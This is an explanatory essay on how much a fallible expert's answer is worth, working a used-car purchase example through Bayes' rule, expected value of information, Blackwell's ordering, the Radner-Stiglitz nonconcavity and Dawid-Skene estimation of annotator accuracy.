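# Asking fallible experts: how wrong answers lower the value of a question

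## The decision to ask, and the ways an expert can be wrong

When an agent (any person or program that has to choose) does not know which of several situations it faces, and the best action depends on the situation, it can ask an expert who probably knows more. An expert here is any source that takes questions, such as a doctor, a paid annotator, the user of a piece of software, or another program. Each question (a query) usually takes money or time, and the answer may be wrong. The agent therefore has to judge whether asking is likely to be worth it, and how much to rely on the answer.

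Most research on this comes from three fields. Decision theory deals with a single choice whose probabilities and payoffs the agent can write down. Active learning concerns programs that learn to classify examples and choose which ones a human should label. Reinforcement learning concerns agents that learn from reward over a long run of actions, sometimes with a mentor who can show or take the right action. In *Online Decision Mediation*, Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2023) point out that the fields measure performance differently. Active learning usually counts only the errors of the finished program, not those it makes while learning. In bandit problems, a simple form of reinforcement learning, losses count from the first round, but the agent normally has nobody to ask.

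### Four ways to proceed

Suppose a buyer finds a used car at an attractive price. The car may be sound or have a hidden fault. She can act now, buying the car or walking away based on what she already knows. She can ask a mechanic. She can explore, which means learning by acting and observing what happens, as on a long test drive. Or she can hedge, which means choosing an action that turns out tolerably whichever possibility is true, such as paying more for a similar car from a dealer who accepts returns.

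Asking and exploring both give her information, but they expose her to different risks. On a test drive she sees for herself how the car behaves, but the brakes may fail while she is driving. If the mechanic inspects the car instead, she avoids that danger but has to rely on the mechanic's judgement.

Some uncertainty can be resolved by only one of these methods. *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (2026) argues that when a user's goal is ambiguous, an AI agent carrying out a task has to get the missing information from the user, and when the goal is clear but the right action is not, the agent should inspect the world with its tools. Sometimes neither is necessary. In *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) propose that an agent should act without asking when one action is acceptable under every admissible reading of what the person wants, and ask when each reading is feasible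 but no single action suits them all. Acting under the first condition is similar to hedging.

### Expected payoff

In this example, the buyer thinks the car is good with probability 0.6 and bad with probability 0.4. "Go" means buying and "stay" means walking away. In units of a hundred dollars, a good car is worth 10 more than its price and a bad one 20 less.

| | Good (probability 0.6) | Bad (probability 0.4) |
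|---|---|---|
| Go | +10 | −20 |
| Stay | 0 | 0 |

The expected payoff of an action is the average of its possible payoffs, weighted by their probabilities. Going has an expected payoff of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, and staying has an expected payoff of 0. According to expected utility theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* presents it, an agent should choose the action with the highest expected utility, where utility measures how much the agent prefers an outcome. Money can stand in for utility here as long as the sums are small compared with the buyer's wealth. So without advice she stays and gets 0, although the car is more likely to be good than bad.

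This result depends on the sizes of the gains and losses, not just their order. The encyclopedia's example is a walker who thinks rain is 60% likely. If a walk with an umbrella scores 5, a soaking 0 and a dry walk with free hands 10, the walker should take the umbrella, because the expected score is 5 with it and 4 without it. If the scores are instead 4, 2 and 8, the order of preference is the same, but the walker should leave the umbrella at home, because the expected score is 4 with it and 4.4 without it.

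If p is the probability that the car is good, going gives the buyer 10p − 20(1 − p) on average, which is above zero only when p exceeds 2/3. She puts the probability at 0.6, a little below that threshold.

Suppose an adviser is never wrong. With probability 0.6, the adviser reports a good car and the buyer gains 10. Otherwise, she doesn't buy and gets 0. Her expected payoff rises from 0 to 6. This increase is the value of perfect information in this problem, and no answer to the same question can be worth more to her.

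### Bayes' rule and the table that describes an expert

Real mechanics make mistakes. Suppose one is right four times in five, whether the car is good or bad, so his accuracy q is 0.8 and his error rate η is 0.2. Among a hundred cars like this one, 60 good and 40 bad, he passes 48 of the good cars and mistakenly passes 8 of the bad ones. Of the 56 cars he passes, 48 are good, so hearing "good" raises the probability that the car is good from 0.6 to 48/56, or about 0.86. He fails 12 good cars and 32 bad ones, so hearing "bad" lowers that probability from 0.6 to 12/44, or about 0.27. The buyer should go after hearing "good" and stay after hearing "bad".

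This is Bayes' rule. In general form:

P(good | answer) = P(good) × P(answer | good) ÷ [P(good) × P(answer | good) + P(bad) × P(answer | bad)]

P(good) is the prior, the probability that the car is good before hearing the answer, and P(answer | good) is the likelihood, the probability of hearing that answer if the car is good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) illustrates the rule with a medical test, which has two success rates: the share of sick patients who test positive and the share of healthy patients who test negative. When these rates differ, as they can widely, a single accuracy figure is not enough.

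The calculation is quicker in odds. The buyer starts at odds of 3 to 2 that the car is good. The mechanic's "good" is four times as likely for a good car as for a bad one (0.8 against 0.2), so it multiplies the odds by 4, to 6 to 1. Her threshold of 2/3 is odds of 2 to 1, so a "good" from any expert changes her decision only if it multiplies her starting odds by more than 4/3.

In this calculation, an expert is a table of the probability of each answer in each state. Here are four mechanics, with invented figures.

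| Mechanic | Answer | Probability if the car is good | Probability if the car is bad | Probability of "good car" after the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even-handed | "Good" | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.86 |
| | "Bad" | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.27 |
| Gloomy | "Good" | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.94 |
| | "Bad" | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.44 |
| Sometimes silent | "Good" | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.91 |
| | "Bad" | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| | "I don't know" | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
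| In the seller's pay | "Good" | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.60 |

The gloomy mechanic is right about 68% of such cars and the even-handed one about 80%, but accuracy alone isn't enough to rank them. If a bad car cost the buyer 80 instead of 20, she would need to be 89% sure the car was good before buying. A "good" from the gloomy mechanic would still make her sure enough to buy, but a "good" from the even-handed one would not.

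### Kinds of error

The simplest kind of error is random. Yan, Chaudhuri and Javidi (2016), in *Active Learning from Imperfect Labelers*, describe a standard model in which each label flips with the same probability whatever the example. An agent facing such a labeler can repeat the query until it is confident, provided that each repetition brings a fresh chance of error. (The mechanic who misses a crack on Monday may well miss it on Tuesday.)

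People often err in practice. In *An Analysis of Active Learning Algorithms using Real-World Crowd-sourced Text Annotations*, Totakura, Singh and colleagues (2026) hired online workers to categorise 3,000 texts from each of three collections. Average accuracy was 74% on news stories and 79% on consumer complaints, but only 56.5% on film plots, which the workers sorted into four genres. Accuracy also varied widely between workers.

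Errors are also unevenly spread in their data. If ten workers were each right on 79% of complaints and made their mistakes independently, all ten would be right on about 270 of the 3,000. In fact they were all right on 671. Some texts are easy, and the mistakes are concentrated on the others. *Active Learning with Imperfect Labels* (2025) models this with an error rate that falls with the labeler's accuracy and rises with the ambiguity of the example. In one of the models that Yan and colleagues use, the upper limit on the error rate rises to one half at the boundary between two categories, where a label may be no better than a coin toss. For anyone who asks only about hard cases, the relevant q is the expert's accuracy on those cases. The mechanic's record on flat tyres, for example, will overstate his accuracy on intermittent electrical faults.

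Errors can also lean consistently in one direction. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a weather model that tracks the daily rise and fall of temperature but always forecasts too high. Its forecasts may be worth their fee only once the excess is subtracted. The paper's method learns such a correction for each expert and applies it to every answer it buys. On four streams of test data, it had lower total costs, fees included, than seven methods that used the answers unchanged. But learning the correction requires feedback. In the paper's setting the true outcome is revealed after every prediction, whereas a buyer who sees one car every ten years has no such record to learn from. A mechanic who is right half the time is useless, but where a record exists, one who is wrong nine times in ten, whatever the car's true state, is as informative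 as one who is right nine times in ten, because the buyer can reverse the answers.

An expert may also abstain, replying "I don't know" instead of answering. Totakura and colleagues' workers declined between 3% and 8% of the texts, depending on the collection. A refusal can still be informative. The third mechanic in the table says "I don't know" more often about bad cars, so that reply should lower the buyer's confidence that the car is good from 0.6 to 0.38. If he said it equally often about good and bad cars, she would learn nothing from it. *Risk-optimal active learning with informative abstention* (Setoudehtazangi and McLachlan, 2026) derives a similar result for labelers, in which a query yields information through the label, if one comes back, and separately through whether the labeler replies or refuses. The separate contribution disappears when the chance of a reply is unrelated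 to the rule that the program is trying to learn.

Errors that several experts share are harder to notice, because agreement looks like confirmation. If ten workers with an average error rate of 26% erred independently while sorting 3,000 news stories, the expected number of stories that all ten got wrong would be far below one. Totakura and colleagues found 89. One was a report that currency traders had turned pessimistic about the dollar. Nine workers filed it under "Business" and one under "Sports", while the official category was "World". Many readers would side with the nine, so some of these shared errors may be mistakes in the official categories.

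AI models have a strong tendency to make the same mistakes. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, put 305 multiple-choice questions to 15 language models. The models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 scored 0.843, better than the average model (roughly 0.75) but worse than the best one (0.905), even though at least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions. Some of the hardest questions had a common cause of error, because they depended on a document that none of the models had seen or a ruling too recent for their training data. Similarly, two mechanics who trust the same forged service record can make the same mistake. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three AI models over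 568 questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

Deliberate deception differs from all of these because the expert chooses the errors. In the closest standard model, described in Yan and colleagues' survey, a fixed share of the labels is wrong, and they can be any of the labels, which makes active learning particularly difficult. The mechanic in the seller's pay passes every car, so his "good" should leave the buyer's probability that the car is good at 0.6. If she knows about the payment, she loses only his fee. If she mistakes him for the even-handed mechanic, she raises that probability to 0.86 and buys the car, at a true expected payoff of −2. A cleverer cheat would give honest verdicts on cheap cars until she trusted him, so no fixed table would describe his answers.

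### Facts, advice and handed-over control

How much damage an expert's mistake does depends on what the expert supplies. A mechanic may report a fact ("the gearbox is worn"), which the buyer combines with her other knowledge and her own payoffs. Or he may recommend an action ("don't buy it"), which mixes his beliefs with his own view of the stakes. Suppose he is 70% sure the car is good but advises against buying it because he dreads an angry customer. At 70%, the buyer would gain 1 on average by buying, so she would have done better to ask him for the probability that the car is good.

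Still, she is free to ignore a recommendation. She loses that freedom when the expert acts on her behalf. In the setting that Jarrett and colleagues study, a program monitors a junior doctor's diagnoses and can accept them, override them or call in a senior doctor. Calling the senior doctor incurs a fee, and the senior doctor's diagnosis is then final and becomes a new example for the program to learn from. Similarly, in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), the agent may defer to a mentor at any step, and the mentor then selects the action. The agent is pessimistic by design and reluctant to experiment, so it relies on the mentor to show it actions it would not try alone.

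In the used-car example, the difference appears when the expert is weak. If a mechanic has an accuracy of 0.55 in both states, his "good" raises the probability that the car is good only to about 0.65. This is below the required 2/3, so a buyer who treats the answer as advice doesn't buy and gets 0. If the mechanic makes the decision instead, he buys whenever he thinks the car is good. He buys a good car with probability 0.6 × 0.55 = 0.33 and a bad one with probability 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.18, for an expected payoff of 3.3 − 3.6 = −0.3. With the even-handed mechanic, the two arrangements have the same expected payoff because the buyer would follow his answer either way.

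Handing over control can still make sense if the expert is good enough, especially when the skill is hard to put into words or there is no time for discussion. For example, a driving instructor uses a second brake pedal when there is no time to tell the learner to brake.

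## Working out what a fallible answer is worth

Without advice, the car buyer walks away and gets 0. A perfect adviser would raise her expected payoff to 6, and a mechanic who is sometimes wrong is worth something in between. To calculate how much, she needs her prior, her payoffs and the table of the mechanic's answers.

### The formula, step by step

The value of an answer is the expected payoff of an agent who decides after hearing it, minus the expected payoff of the same agent deciding without it. Write s for the state, r for the reply and u(a, s) for the payoff of action a in state s:

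Value = Σᵣ maxₐ Σₛ P(s) P(r | s) u(a, s) − maxₐ Σₛ P(s) u(a, s)

In *Multi-agent decision making*, Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) calculate the first term in three steps. For each possible reply, they find the action with the highest expected payoff given that reply, then weight that payoff by the probability of hearing the reply. They then add up the weighted payoffs. From this total they subtract the second term, which is the expected payoff the agent could have had without asking, and then any fee.

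The even-handed mechanic is right four times in five. The buyer hears "good" with probability 0.56, and the car is then good with probability 6/7, so she goes, with an expected payoff of 10 × 6/7 − 20 × 1/7, or about 5.7. She hears "bad" with probability 0.44, and going would then lose her almost 12 on average, so she stays and gets 0. Her expected payoff with his answer is therefore 0.56 × 5.7 + 0.44 × 0 = 3.2. Without him she would have had 0, so his answer is worth 3.2, or $320.

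The maximum is inside the sum because she may choose a different action after each reply. If one action were best whatever she heard, the two terms would be equal and the answer would be worth nothing. As long as she has the mechanic's table right, the value can't be negative, because she can always ignore the reply and do what she would have done without it.

### Accuracy, fees and the break-even point

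Now suppose the mechanic is right with probability q, whether the car is good or bad. Buying after "good" adds 10 × 0.6q − 20 × 0.4(1 − q) = 14q − 8 to the buyer's expected payoff. Buying after "bad" adds 10 × 0.6(1 − q) − 20 × 0.4q = 6 − 14q. She buys after a given answer only if that amount is positive.

| Accuracy q | Best response | Value of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Below 3/7 (0.429) | Go after "bad", stay after "good" | 6 − 14q |
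| From 3/7 to 4/7 | Stay whatever he says | 0 |
| Above 4/7 (0.571) | Go after "good", stay after "bad" | 14q − 8 |

If the mechanic charges 1, asking is worth it when 14q − 8 exceeds 1, so the break-even accuracy is 9/14, or 0.643. If he charges 3, the break-even accuracy rises to 11/14, or 0.786. At that fee, asking the mechanic with an accuracy of 0.8 is still worth it, but only by 0.2, because his answer is worth 3.2.

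The same reasoning covers any choice between going and staying where going gains in one state and loses in the other. Let A be the probability of the good state times the gain (6 here) and B the probability of the bad state times the loss (8 here). For an expert who is right at least half the time, the value is q(A + B) minus the larger of A and B, or zero if that is negative. The break-even accuracy is therefore

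q* = (fee + larger of A and B) ÷ (A + B)

Higher stakes make a given fee matter less. If every payoff were ten times as large, a fee of 1 would put the break-even accuracy at 81/140, or 0.579. But no increase in the stakes brings it below 4/7, because that floor depends only on the ratio of A to B. The floor is 1/2 when A and B are equal, so that the buyer has no preference between going and staying, and it rises as her preference for either one gets stronger. If she thought the car good with probability 0.3 instead of 0.6, A would be 3, B would be 14, and the floor would be about 0.82, so the mechanic with an accuracy of 0.8 would be useless to her even free of charge.

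### The expert who is reliably wrong

A mechanic who is right one time in ten is worth 6 − 1.4 = 4.6 to the buyer, because she can reverse his verdicts. At a fee of 1, she should hire any mechanic whose accuracy is above 9/14 or below 5/14, and none in between. Few honest mechanics are wrong this often, but a form with its two boxes swapped would produce such answers, as would an adviser who nearly always lies.

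To reverse the answers, though, the buyer has to know which expert gave them. Immorlica, Lucier and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from a Mixture of Information Sources*, compare people who see the source of each answer with people who see only the answer. Suppose a garage employs two mechanics, with accuracies of 0.9 and 0.1, and either is equally likely to inspect the car. A report that names the mechanic is worth 4.6, whichever one wrote it. Without the name, the report is right half the time and is worth nothing. Immorlica and colleagues prove that an answer from a hidden source is equivalent to an answer from the average of the possible tables, and that knowing the source never makes an answer less informative.

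Not knowing which expert gave an answer lowers its value even when no expert is reliably wrong. One of the paper's examples, adapted to cars, has three equally likely mechanics: one passes every car, one fails every car, and one is always right. If the buyer doesn't know which mechanic wrote the report, it has an accuracy of 2/3 and is worth 1.33 to her. A signed report is worth 2, because she can ignore the two useless mechanics and gets a perfect answer a third of the time.

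### False alarms and missed faults

Most experts make one kind of mistake more often than the other. Let f be the mechanic's rate of false alarms, the share of good cars that he fails, and m his rate of misses, the share of bad cars that he passes. As long as the buyer does best to follow him, his answer is worth

6 − 6f − 8m

The 6 is the value of perfect information, and misses and false alarms reduce it at different rates. A percentage point of misses reduces it by a third more than a percentage point of false alarms. If a bad car cost her 80 instead of 20, the 8 in the formula would become 32, and a point of misses would reduce the value by more than five times as much as a point of false alarms.

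For the four mechanics of the earlier table, the values are:

| Mechanic | False alarms | Misses | Value if a bad car costs 20 | Value if it costs 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even-handed | 0.20 | 0.20 | 3.2 | 0 |
| Gloomy | 0.50 | 0.05 | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| Sometimes silent (counting "I don't know" as a fail) | 0.30 | 0.10 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| In the seller's pay | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |

At the original stakes, the best of the four mechanics is the one who sometimes says "I don't know", although he gives a correct verdict on only 58% of cars, compared with 80% for the even-handed mechanic. The buyer stays home after "I don't know", just as she would after "bad", so she loses nothing when he says it about a bad car. She needs to be able to trust his "good", and he says "good" about only one bad car in ten.

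The ranking of the mechanics also depends on the stakes. The even-handed mechanic is worth more than the gloomy one if a bad car costs less than 30, and worth less if it costs more than that.

### Adding noise, and experts nobody can rank

Suppose the even-handed mechanic phones his verdict to a receptionist, who passes it on to the buyer but reverses it one time in ten. The accuracy of what the buyer hears drops from 0.8 to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, and its value drops from 3.2 to 2.36. Statisticians call this garbling, meaning that each answer may change to another with a probability that depends on the answer but not on the true state.

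Garbling can never raise the value of an answer for anyone, whatever the decision, because a buyer who hears the mechanic directly could garble the verdict herself. She could roll a ten-sided die, reverse the verdict on a 1, and act as she would have on the receptionist's message. She would then do exactly as well as with the receptionist, so her best use of the direct verdict must do at least as well.

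The converse is harder to prove. If every decision maker does at least as well with one expert as with another in every decision, then the second expert's answers must be a garbling of the first's. The statistician David Blackwell proved this for problems with two possible states in *Comparison of Experiments* (1951) and left the general case open. *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) credits Sherman and Stein with extending the proof to experiments with finitely many outcomes, and removes that restriction. An expert who is better for everybody in every decision is "more informative" in Blackwell's ordering.

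The 1951 paper gives a simple test for comparing two experts who each give one of two answers about which of two states holds. Each expert's answers can leave the listener with one of two probabilities, and one expert is more informative than the other exactly when his lower probability is at least as low and his higher one at least as high. The even-handed mechanic leaves the buyer at 0.27 or 0.86. Hearing his answer through the receptionist leaves her at about 0.35 or 0.81, which lies inside that range, as it must. The gloomy mechanic leaves her at 0.44 or 0.94. The two mechanics' ranges overlap, but neither contains the other, so Blackwell's ordering doesn't rank them, and nobody can say which is better without knowing the decision.

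Blackwell applied the test to a sampling problem. Suppose a researcher knows how common a gene and an illness are in the population, and wants to know whether carrying the gene is unrelated to the illness or linked to it to a specific degree. She can sample carriers or non-carriers and check them for the illness, or sample sick or healthy people and check them for the gene. If carriers are the rarest of the four groups, she learns more from examining a carrier than a member of any other group, whatever she plans to do with the result. But she can't generally rank sick people and healthy people against each other in this way.

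Merging two answers into one is a form of garbling, even though it involves no chance. If the sometimes-silent mechanic reported only "pass" or "not a pass", the buyer would lose nothing, since she doesn't buy after either "bad" or "I don't know". But a buyer for whom a bad car costs only 5 would buy without any advice or after "I don't know", and would decline only after "bad". The full answers are worth 0.2 to her, and the merged ones are worth nothing.

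Summaries and votes are garblings too. Zhang and colleagues use this to show that when several language models vote on an answer, or debate it, the result is never more informative than the models' pooled private information. Their method multiplies the probabilities that the models assign to each option, and it beat voting and debate on six sets of multiple-choice questions. The multiplication is exact only if the models' information is independent given the right answer, and the method becomes overconfident when the models' training data overlap.

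### Answers too weak to change anything

The mechanic with an accuracy of 0.55 gives the buyer a little information, but she stays home whatever he says, so his opinion is worth nothing to her.

De Lara and Gossner (2019), in *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information*, turn this into a general test. They define an agent's confidence set as all the beliefs at which every action that is best now would still be best. An answer has positive value if and only if it has some chance of moving the agent's belief outside this set. For the buyer, the set runs from 0 to 2/3.

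In one of their examples, the agent chooses between an action that pays 3 in one state and 0 in the other, an action that pays 0 and 2.5, and a safe one that pays 2 in both. The safe action is best as long as the probability of the second state is between 1/3 and 4/5. An agent who starts at 1/2 therefore gains nothing from an answer that keeps her within those limits. (Without the safe action, she would change her mind at 6/11. A hedge can make weak advice worthless.)

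De Lara and Gossner also give upper and lower bounds on the value of an answer, based on how far it moves the agent's belief. The bounds take different forms for three kinds of agent.

An agent is confident if her belief lies well inside her confidence set. An answer is worth at most a constant times the average distance by which her new belief falls outside the set. The car buyer at 0.6 is confident, so small changes in her belief are worth nothing to her.

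An undecided agent is indifferent between two or more actions, so any answer that favours one of them helps. The answer's value is proportional to how far, on average, it moves her belief in the directions that break the tie. If the buyer's initial belief were exactly 2/3, a mechanic with an accuracy of 0.55 would be worth about 0.67 to her, and one with 0.6 would be worth twice as much.

To a flexible agent, who can adjust her action by small amounts as an investor can, an answer is worth roughly the average *square* of the distance that her belief moves. Consider a forecaster who announces a probability of rain and whose penalty is the square of her error. If she starts at 1/2, an adviser with accuracy q is worth (q − 1/2)² to her. Weak advice therefore has some value, but very little. An adviser with accuracy 0.55 is worth 0.0025, while one with accuracy 0.6, which is twice as far above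 1/2, is worth 0.01, or four times as much.

One person can be all three at different times. In De Lara and Gossner's example, a homeowner decides whether to insure against a loss and how much cover to buy, with a fixed charge for any policy. She receives news that moves her probability of a loss up or down by a small ε. If her risk is well below the level at which insurance becomes worthwhile, the news is worth nothing. At that level, its value is proportional to ε. Above it, where the news only changes how much cover she buys, its value is proportional to ε².

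### The first unit of information

In 1984 the economists Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz published a theorem that seems to show that weak answers are worthless in general. Let θ measure the amount of information an agent buys, starting from none at θ = 0, and let V(θ) be her expected payoff with that amount, before subtracting its price. Under conditions that look mild, the slope of V at zero is zero. This means that the marginal value of information is zero when she has none, even if she can adjust her action as finely as she likes.

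Chade and Schlee (2001), in *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information*, give the intuition. At θ = 0 the replies carry no information, so the agent takes the same action, a₀, after all of them. A little more information has two effects. It changes the probabilities of the replies in each state, and it may lead her to adjust her action. The adjustment makes no difference at first, because a₀ is already the best action and small departures from the best cost or gain almost nothing. That leaves the change in probabilities:

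V′(0) = Σₛ P(s) u(a₀, s) × Σᵣ dP(r | s)/dθ

The last sum is zero because the probabilities of the replies in any state add up to 1, so any increase in one must be offset by decreases in others. She does the same thing after every reply, so moving probability between replies doesn't affect how well she does.

If a small amount of information is worth nothing and a larger amount is worth something, its value must rise faster than its amount over some range. Economists call this a nonconcavity. Suppose the car buyer can choose any accuracy from 0.5 to 1 and pays by the percentage point. The first seven points are worthless to her and each later point is worth $14. If a point costs less than $12, she should buy all fifty and get a perfect inspection. If it costs more, she should buy none, so a moderately good inspection is never her best choice at any price.

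The theorem's generality depends on two main conditions. The reply probabilities must change smoothly with θ at zero, and the agent's best action must move continuously away from a single starting point that is the same for every reply. Radner and Stiglitz also assumed finitely many states and replies. Chade and Schlee extend the result to infinitely many of both, and give examples of it failing when the conditions are not met.

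One failure comes from ties. An agent who is indifferent between two actions may switch on the slightest evidence, so the first unit has positive value to her. Another comes from replies that are rare but decisive. Suppose a mechanic searches for a car's complete service history, which would prove that it is sound. If the car is good, he finds the history with probability θ, and otherwise he reports nothing. When θ is small, he is unlikely to find the history, but finding it would still change the buyer's mind a great deal. His search is therefore worth 6θ to her even when θ is small, although she starts at the same 0.6 as before.

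Whether the theorem applies also depends on how the amount of information, θ, enters the answer. If θ counts independent measurements of some quantity with normally distributed errors, the reply probabilities change too abruptly at zero for the theorem to apply. Several well-known economic models avoid the nonconcavity by treating information this way. If θ instead multiplies the quantity within a single noisy reading, as when a firm moves its price further from one at which sales reveal nothing, the theorem applies. Chade and Schlee tentatively find counting measurements a reasonable description of consumers learning about a product's quality, but less so of firms learning about demand.

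In an earlier version, *Increasing Returns in the Value of Information* (2000), Chade and Schlee called the theorem's assumptions "fairly strong". But they also doubt that anyone can rule out increasing returns in a fairly general model. In one of their examples, with normally distributed measurements, the first unit has positive value and each further unit is worth more than the last. *On the Economic Value of Signals* (Bagh and Kusunose, 2019) also gives conditions under which information shows increasing returns throughout. Chade and Schlee prove that if the first unit is worth nothing and costs something, no rescaling of θ turns the buyer's problem into one with a single smooth peak.

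De Lara and Gilotte (2007), in *A tight sufficient condition for Radner-Stiglitz nonconcavity in the value of information*, give a condition that depends only on how far the answers move the agent's belief on average. If that distance shrinks faster than θ as θ goes to zero, the first unit is worth nothing to anybody, whatever their payoffs. If it doesn't, then under general assumptions the first unit has positive value for some decision, but not necessarily for every decision. For the buyer who pays by the percentage point, each point moves her belief by a roughly constant amount, so the condition fails. The first point is still worthless to her at 0.6, but it would be worth something at 2/3.

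De Lara and Gossner's bounds show how the answer varies with the agent and the source. In the first two rows of this table, the amount of information is the time spent observing.

| How the information arrives | Confident agent | Undecided agent | Flexible agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous noisy readings (Brownian motion) | Zero | Infinite | Positive |
| Occasional events whose frequency depends on the state (a Poisson process) | Positive if one event would change her action, otherwise zero | Positive | Positive |
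| Two equally likely replies that move the belief in proportion to the amount | Zero | Positive | Zero |

The entries give the value of the first unit. One entry is infinite because continuous readings move a belief in proportion to the square root of the time, and the square root grows infinitely fast at the start.

Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, objects to how these results measure information. Radner and Stiglitz, and those who followed them, fix a particular family of sources and vary how informative the source is within it. Whitmeyer instead measures information by how far it moves beliefs on average, for example by the expected fall in entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. Many sources supply the same amount, and he lets the agent use whichever best suits her decision. The value of information then never has increasing returns,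 and the first unit is always worth something, provided that at least two actions are each best under some belief.

The proof relies on mixing two sources, one that supplies a small amount of information and one that supplies a large amount. An agent can toss a coin to decide which to consult. On average, she gets an amount of information and a value halfway between those of the two sources, so the best source supplying that intermediate amount must be worth at least the average of their values.

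Applied to the car, the argument implies that weak information can have value. The mechanic with an accuracy of 0.55 removes about 0.007 bits of the buyer's 0.97 bits of uncertainty, but his opinion is worth nothing. A lottery ticket with a 0.7% chance of winning a perfect inspection removes the same 0.007 bits on average. It is worth about 0.04, or $4, because the inspection may change what she does if she wins.

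Whitmeyer also considers the opposite case, in which an adversary picks the least useful source of each size. With finitely many actions and states, the first unit is then worth nothing for almost any starting belief.

Both results are correct, and which one applies depends on who chooses the form of the answer. Someone who consults an existing expert with mediocre accuracy usually can't choose that form, so the threshold at 4/7 applies to her. But a person who can choose the question has some of the freedom that Whitmeyer assumes. If a buyer asks a hurried mechanic for his general impression, he may say nothing that could change her mind. She may do better to ask him to spend the same ten minutes looking for the one document that would.

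## Measuring reliability, asking again and asking someone else

So far the buyer has taken the mechanic's accuracy as given. In practice somebody has to estimate it, and that costs money too. The estimate also affects whether the buyer should pay for a second opinion.

### Test questions

An agent can measure an expert's reliability directly by asking questions it already knows the answers to. Firms that pay online workers to label data hide such questions among the real ones. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) calls this a fundamental and widely used form of quality control.

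If a mechanic gets 80 of 100 test cars right, the 95% confidence interval for his accuracy runs from about 0.72 to 0.88. The interval's width is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tests, so with 20 right out of 25 it is twice as wide, from about 0.64 to 0.96. The break-even accuracy is 0.643 for a fee of 1 and 0.786 for a fee of 3, so the hundred tests are enough to show that he is worth the lower fee, but not whether he is worth the higher one.

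Test questions can cost as much as real ones and give the buyer no information about the car she is considering, so their value depends on how many real questions will follow. Suppose a dealer regularly sees cars like the buyer's and never learns how they turn out. Her mechanic charges 1, and she thinks he is equally likely to have an accuracy of 0.9 or to be guessing. Without testing him, she should treat him as having an accuracy of 0.7, which earns her 0.8 per car after his fee. She could instead give him ten test cars and keep him only if he gets at least eight right. A mechanic with an accuracy of 0.9 passes this test 93% of the time, and a guesser about 5% of the time. Her expected payoff rises to 1.62 per car, so she recovers the ten test fees by the thirteenth real car. For someone buying a single car, the ten fees would exceed the value of even a perfect answer, which is 6.

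In *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing*, Liu, Ihler and Steyvers study this trade-off for workers who estimate quantities such as prices and can answer only a limited number of questions. When test questions alone determine a worker's score, their rule of thumb is to use about the square root of the number of answers the worker will give. That means 10 tests among 100 answers, and 100 among 10,000.

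A short test also leaves some workers' scores much less certain than others'. *Cheaper and Better* (2015) simulated 31 workers labeling 1,000 items, with ten test questions to judge them by. A selection method that penalised uncertain scores hired fewer than ten workers and gave more accurate results than a method that spent the whole budget on the top scorers.

If test questions come from a small pool, they keep recurring and workers may recognise them. Test questions also have to be as hard as the real ones, but hard questions are the least likely to have known answers.

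### Estimating accuracy from agreement

When nobody knows the right answers, the agent can still compare experts, but simple measures of agreement are a poor guide. Passonneau and Carpenter, in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, argue that high agreement is neither necessary nor sufficient for good labels. Two labelers who always give the wrong answer to a yes-or-no question agree every time. But suppose 95% of items belong to one category and two labelers are each right 90% of the time, independently. They agree on 82% of items, but chance alone would produce 76%, because both use the common label so often. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, is only 0.25 for these two good labelers.

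Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, studied how to measure how often the people compiling patient records make mistakes. The patients' true responses were unavailable, so their procedure estimates those responses and the error rates together.

Suppose three mechanics, Ana, Ben and Cal, each inspect the same 20 cars.

| Verdicts | Number of cars |
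|---|---|
| All three agree | 10 |
| Ana disagrees with the other two | 2 |
| Ben disagrees with the other two | 4 |
| Cal disagrees with the other two | 4 |

To keep the arithmetic short, the procedure below assumes that "good" and "bad" are evenly balanced in each row, so one accuracy figure per mechanic is enough.

1. Take the majority verdict on each car as a first guess at the truth.
2. Score each mechanic against these guesses. Ana matches 18 of 20, for an accuracy of 0.9, and Ben and Cal match 16 each, for 0.8.
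3. Use Bayes' rule and these accuracies to work out how likely each verdict is to be right. On the two cars where Ana stands alone, her accuracy gives odds of 9 to 1 in her favour. Ben's and Cal's give 4 to 1 each, or 16 to 1 together, in favour of their verdict. The odds are therefore 16 to 9 against Ana, and she is right with probability 0.36.
4. Score the mechanics again, counting probabilities as fractions of a car. Each of those two cars now adds 0.36 of a correct answer to Ana's score and 0.64 to Ben's and Cal's.
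5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the figures settle.

| Round | Probability that Ana is right when she stands alone | Ana's accuracy | Ben's and Cal's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0 | 0.900 | 0.800 |
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.893 | 0.761 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.896 | 0.749 |
| 3 | 0.49 | 0.901 | 0.744 |
| 4 | 0.52 | 0.906 | 0.742 |
| Final | 0.72 | 0.947 | 0.724 |

By the fourth round, the procedure picks Ana's answer even though the other two disagree with her. Alternating between estimating answers and accuracies is an example of the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm, which Dawid and Skene call "slow but sure".

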